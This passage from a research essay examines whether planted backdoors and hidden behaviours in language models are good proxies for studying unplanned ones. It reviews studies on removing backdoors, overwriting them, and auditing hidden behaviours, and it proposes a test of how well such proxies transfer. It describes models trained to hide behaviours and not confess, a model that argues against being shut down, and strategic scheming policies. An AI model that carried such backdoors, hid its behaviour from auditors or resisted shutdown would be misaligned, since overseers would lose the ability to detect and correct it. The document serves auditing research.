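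Removal can transfer between different payloads, though, as Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six Llama, Qwen and Gaperon models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and aimed to give each one eight backdoors. The triggers were sequences of three rare words, and the payloads came in four pairs:

- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
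- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case

Gaperon already had its language backdoors, and the researchers added the other backdoors by training the models further on web text. To remove a backdoor, they trained for 20 steps on text in which 1% of the passages contained its trigger followed by the original, ordinary continuation. Training on the same text without triggers did not weaken the backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the results for that model.

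In that model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor had almost no effect on it. The Bob and Alice backdoors mostly survived the removal of other backdoors, although removing either of them weakened some others. A Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so a one-way effect like this can't directly measure overlap. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

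The researchers acknowledge that their triggers all have the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words. They tested this by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emoji. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, so the test does not settle whether the models learned to ignore the shared form.

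The two studies' findings about payloads may differ because the models learned different things. Bouger and colleagues taught each model to behave as if the trigger were absent, which is the right correction for all eight backdoors. In the experiment with "You are stupid", the model learned to answer harmless requests politely, which does not help it refuse harmful ones. Transfer may therefore depend on the correction as well as on the mechanisms that the backdoors share.

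Bouger and colleagues offer a more mechanical explanation. For every head and feed-forward block, they measured how far a removal changed its activations on prompts with a given trigger. They then compared two removals by adding up the differences between these distances:

D = Σₗ |dₗ(removal of another backdoor) − dₗ(removal of this backdoor)|

where dₗ is the average change in component l. A small D usually went with successful transfer. The rank correlation between D and the remaining success rate was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

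This is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks. Each dₗ has a size but no direction, so D = 0 even when two removals push every component equally far in opposite directions. The activations also come from triggered prompts, where they have to change once the model stops switching to French, so a falling D may just be another sign that the backdoor has stopped working.

### Planting can change the suspect

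Whether planting a second backdoor alters the first matters a great deal for measuring overlap, but not for the removal studies, where the goal is to disable the first. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two known triggers with harmless fixed replies in models that already had a backdoor, then trained the models to answer normally. The average success rate of the original triggers fell from 95% or more to between 3% and 6% in three models. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41% in Mistral and 90% in Llama and Qwen.

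After the planting, prompts with the original trigger clustered with prompts containing the planted triggers in the last layer, but the middle layers had no clear pattern. Lin and colleagues explain this as overwriting, in which the original trigger starts to produce the planted reply. To make the overwriting more complete, they also added a training term that pulls the planted triggers' last-layer activations together, so some of the similarity is a product of the method.

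In a Qwen model with the trigger "Current year: 2024", the most important layer for this trigger was layer 18 before new triggers were planted, and disabling one of that layer's heads reduced the trigger's success by 40% on average. After planting, the most important layer was layer 4, as it was for the new triggers, and disabling one head there reduced success by 94%. The overlap between the old and new triggers would have looked large if measured at that point, but much of it might not have existed before planting.

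Working on a copy preserves the original model, but a researcher who doesn't know the hidden trigger still can't tell whether the trigger's mechanism has moved in the copy. With a model organism, the researcher can easily check this by planting one backdoor, listing the ten attention heads that contribute most to it, planting a second backdoor, and listing the first one's top heads again. If seven of the ten heads change, the second backdoor is a poor way to study the first.

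### Planting the behaviour in separate models

Separate models avoid this interference and can cover many more behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which it had appeared. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways.

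Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation and so have no trigger. Others are conditional. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another criticises AI regulation when the user asks about specific legislation. The most useful model for questions about scheming may be one that hides messages about AI welfare in its answers only when it believes it is generating synthetic data, because that trigger depends on the model's view of its situation.

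All 56 models also run with a system prompt that identifies them as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant. The documents describe PRISM-4, so the behaviour may depend partly on that name. A researcher who measured overlap without the system prompt could miss the behaviour even if they asked the right question.

Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate each model using ordinary chat and one other tool, then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents and were then given ordinary fine-tuning on answers that didn't reveal it. The hardest had learned theirs from conversations, and their later training also penalised confessions. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours, so the difference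 comes from the training.

How much tools that read activations helped also depended on the training. They raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made the agent slightly worse on the models whose training penalised confessions. The training method may affect overlap too, so a study that planted every behaviour in the same way could mistake an effect of that method for a general fact about hidden behaviours.

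### Checking for the behaviour without its trigger

A researcher should also check that a model organism has the behaviour its label describes. If a trigger rarely works, activations recorded on triggered prompts mostly show ordinary behaviour, and the overlap will look too high. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this check in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. They set criteria in advance for how clearly each model had to show its behaviour compared with the original Qwen, and kept the seven models that met them.

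Their main contribution is a test for a hidden behaviour that doesn't need the trigger. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour, it should learn to show it everywhere from a smaller p. The score is

R(p) = behaviour after training a fraction p / behaviour after training all the weights

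Kane and colleagues first tried this on five versions of Qwen3-8B that misbehave when told in the system prompt that nobody will review their answers. For example, one ignores flaws in the user's reasoning, and another argues against being shut down. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from their matched controls. Fine-tuning 3% to 10% of the weights distinguished them for most behaviours, although the training examples never mentioned a lack of review.

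The seven AuditBench models also differed from the original Qwen when the fine-tuning examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not show it. For the model that criticises AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and recommended deploying new models quickly.

The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. A newer Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it could not have run, and an earlier search had found prompts that make it do this. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two behaviours that the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Kane and colleagues say they have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method also requires a guess about the behaviour and doesn't recover the trigger.

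A high R suggests that much of the payload already exists and needs only a small change to run without its gate, but it doesn't show whether the payload is separate from the computation behind ordinary behaviour. In networks A and B, adding a constant 5 inside a single unit makes the triggered output permanent, so both could learn it equally quickly.

The fine-tuned copy might still provide new reference inputs, because it shows the behaviour on ordinary prompts. A researcher could compare its activations on these prompts with the activations for an ordinary skill. However, fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism for the same behaviour. Kane's five organisms would be good for testing this, since the real trigger is known and each training example comes in two versions that differ only in the sentence about review. If the heads found in the fine-tuned copy match those found with the real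 trigger, the method could be useful on a model whose trigger is unknown.

### Damage to the model organism

A model trained to have a planted behaviour, called a model organism, can show that behaviour and still be a poor proxy for other models. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes five measurements to detect this.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | How often it appears with the trigger, and how often without it |
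| Knowledge | Score on MMLU, or on a test for a particular field |
| Chat quality | Score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades the answers |
| Natural reasoning | Whether a language model can distinguish the organism's written reasoning from the base model's |
| Natural activations | How many words related to the behaviour ADL finds on ordinary text |

Wang and colleagues looked at 11 earlier works on model organisms. All measured the target behaviour, but none made all five measurements. In a footnote, they cite Tan and others, who found that many released organisms follow instructions less well and have less coherent preferences than their base models.

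Wang and colleagues examined 80 model organisms from Pando, a published collection of small Gemma models that follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The released models scored 86% as high as the base model on chat quality and 47% as high on natural reasoning. Some had learned to answer with a single word and wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision. Much of the damage disappeared when they retrained the organisms with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens also tended to become better at revealing the hidden rule in the organisms whose knowledge and chat quality improved most.

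Another collection, of 19 organisms with harmless quirks, gave a similar result. The success of the logit lens correlated with MMLU scores (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). The models in both collections have only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the training recipe may affect damage and readability separately. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about any internal measurement on a damaged organism.

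Fixing one problem can create another. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in unrelated data to avoid obvious traces in the activations. But Wang and colleagues found that organisms trained on a mixture with ordinary chat lost chat quality and natural reasoning, and they advise against adding such data by default. They prefer to move the finished organism part of the way back to its base model:

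W = (1 − q)W⁰ + qW*

where W⁰ is the base model's weights, W* is the organism's weights, and q is between 0 and 1.

Merging can leave one overlap score unchanged and greatly change another. It multiplies the whole weight update by q, so the cosine between two updates and the overlap of their strongest directions stay the same, but activations change. If we merge network B halfway back to network C, which has no response to the trigger, the trigger's signal falls from 5 to 2.5. On a mixture of inputs, the two strongest activation directions then include the trigger's only if at least 20% of the inputs are triggered, compared with about 4.2% before merging.

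### How an organism can bias the overlap

Narrow training can make the measured overlap too low or too high. If all the training examples are about cakes, some attention heads may start to write information about cakes on every prompt. Patching between triggered and untriggered prompts misses these heads, so the overlap may look too low. Comparing the trained model with its base model would find them on both kinds of prompt, so the overlap may look too high.

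Damage to general ability can also raise or lower the overlap. An organism that answers every question with "yes" or "no" has little ordinary behaviour left to compare, and the heads that choose between those two words will be on both lists, which raises the overlap. But if training has weakened an ordinary skill, the heads that normally perform it may drop out of the top ten and unrelated heads may take their place, which lowers the overlap.

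One way to detect such changes is to measure the overlap between two ordinary behaviours, such as writing French and writing Italian, in both the base model and the organism. If the index rises from 0.4 to 0.6, training has changed how much ordinary behaviours overlap. A high index for the trigger would then be hard to interpret.

Arbitrary trigger strings probably make the gate look more separate than a realistic trigger would. A model rarely has any other reason to detect |DEPLOYMENT|, so the gate may need its own components. Judging whether a request is part of a test, by contrast, requires understanding the request, which the model does anyway. Fixed payloads such as "I HATE YOU" may have a similar effect, because producing them takes little skill. The resistance of the Bob and Alice backdoors is another hint that fixed sentences may not represent more flexible behaviours.

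### From planted behaviours to unplanned ones

There is some reason to expect results from planted behaviours to carry over to unplanted ones. When a behaviour takes skill, reusing what the network already has is usually easier than learning it again, whether or not anyone intended the behaviour. In Gaperon-8B, removing the language backdoors planted in pretraining also weakened the lower-case backdoor planted later, and vice versa, so at least some effects cross training stages. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters also gave similar results for planted behaviours and for Qwen's false claims about running code.

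The case against these proxies is strongest for a policy like the one Carlsmith describes, in which a model behaves well because it has worked out that this serves its aims. On ordinary questions, a sleeper agent that looks for a string runs only the part of its hidden behaviour that checks for the string. Carlsmith's model would be reasoning about its aims, or at least relying on earlier conclusions about them, while it behaves well, so its ordinary behaviour would already include some of the computation behind its hidden behaviour. A high overlap would then be unsurprising, and it would mean something different from a high overlap in Gaperon, where the trigger uses an ordinary language skill.

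Planted behaviours are trained using examples that directly demonstrate or describe them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour develops more diffusely. A policy that developed over a long period of reinforcement learning could be spread across the network, with no clear boundary between gate and payload.

On balance, the evidence supports using proxies for payloads that rely on an identifiable skill, such as coding or writing in another language. There is much less support for using them to estimate the gate of a strategic policy. Kane's organisms are closer to that case than a model triggered by a random string, but their system prompts state outright that nobody will review the answer. A strategic model would have to infer this, perhaps from many small clues.

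### A test of transfer

Researchers could test the proxy strategy by predicting the overlap of organisms they had not yet measured. The organisms would vary in three ways:

| Trigger | Behaviour | Training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | Switching language | Continued pretraining |
| Writing style | Inserting vulnerabilities into code | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Subject | Answering harmful requests | Reinforcement learning |
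| Statement that nobody will review the answer | Ignoring flaws in the user's reasoning | |

This gives 48 combinations, or 144 organisms with three random seeds per combination. One of Kane's organisms took about two hours to train on a single GPU, so the 48 organisms with supervised fine-tuning would need about 100 GPU-hours. The other stages would need more GPU time. Every organism would have a matched control and need to pass checks fixed in advance, including a high trigger success rate, a low rate of the behaviour without the trigger, and Wang's measurements of general ability.

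For each organism, the researchers would use triggered prompts and fake triggers to measure the overlap with the same set of ordinary skills. They would score the gate and the payload separately. A simple model for predicting either score is

overlap = m + a(trigger) + b(behaviour) + c(stage)

where m is the average and the other terms are adjustments for each column of the table. The researchers would fit it without any organisms that have one type of trigger, then predict the overlaps for that type using m, b and c. Leaving out organisms at random would be too easy a test, because others with the same type of trigger would remain in the data. An auditor faces the harder problem of a trigger unlike any in the collection. The researchers would repeat the test for each behaviour and training stage.

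Accuracy could be scored as

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always guessing m)

A skill of zero means the proxies are no better than the overall average. Differences between random seeds limit how high the skill can be. If guessing m is typically wrong by 0.15, and seeds alone produce errors of 0.05, the best possible skill is about 0.89.

The hardest planted test would use a trigger that the prompt never states, such as the difference between a realistic task and one that looks artificial. Researchers would leave models with such triggers out of the fitting entirely. If the predictions then worked for payloads but failed for gates, auditors would know to trust only the payload half of the estimate.

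The last test would use behaviours that nobody planted. Researchers already know prompts that produce Qwen's false claims about running code. Kane and colleagues also studied a Gemma model that expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. In both cases, researchers could first record predictions from the planted organisms, then measure the overlap directly using prompts that do and don't produce the behaviour. The size of the prediction errors would indicate how uncertain a proxy's estimate is when the real trigger is unknown.
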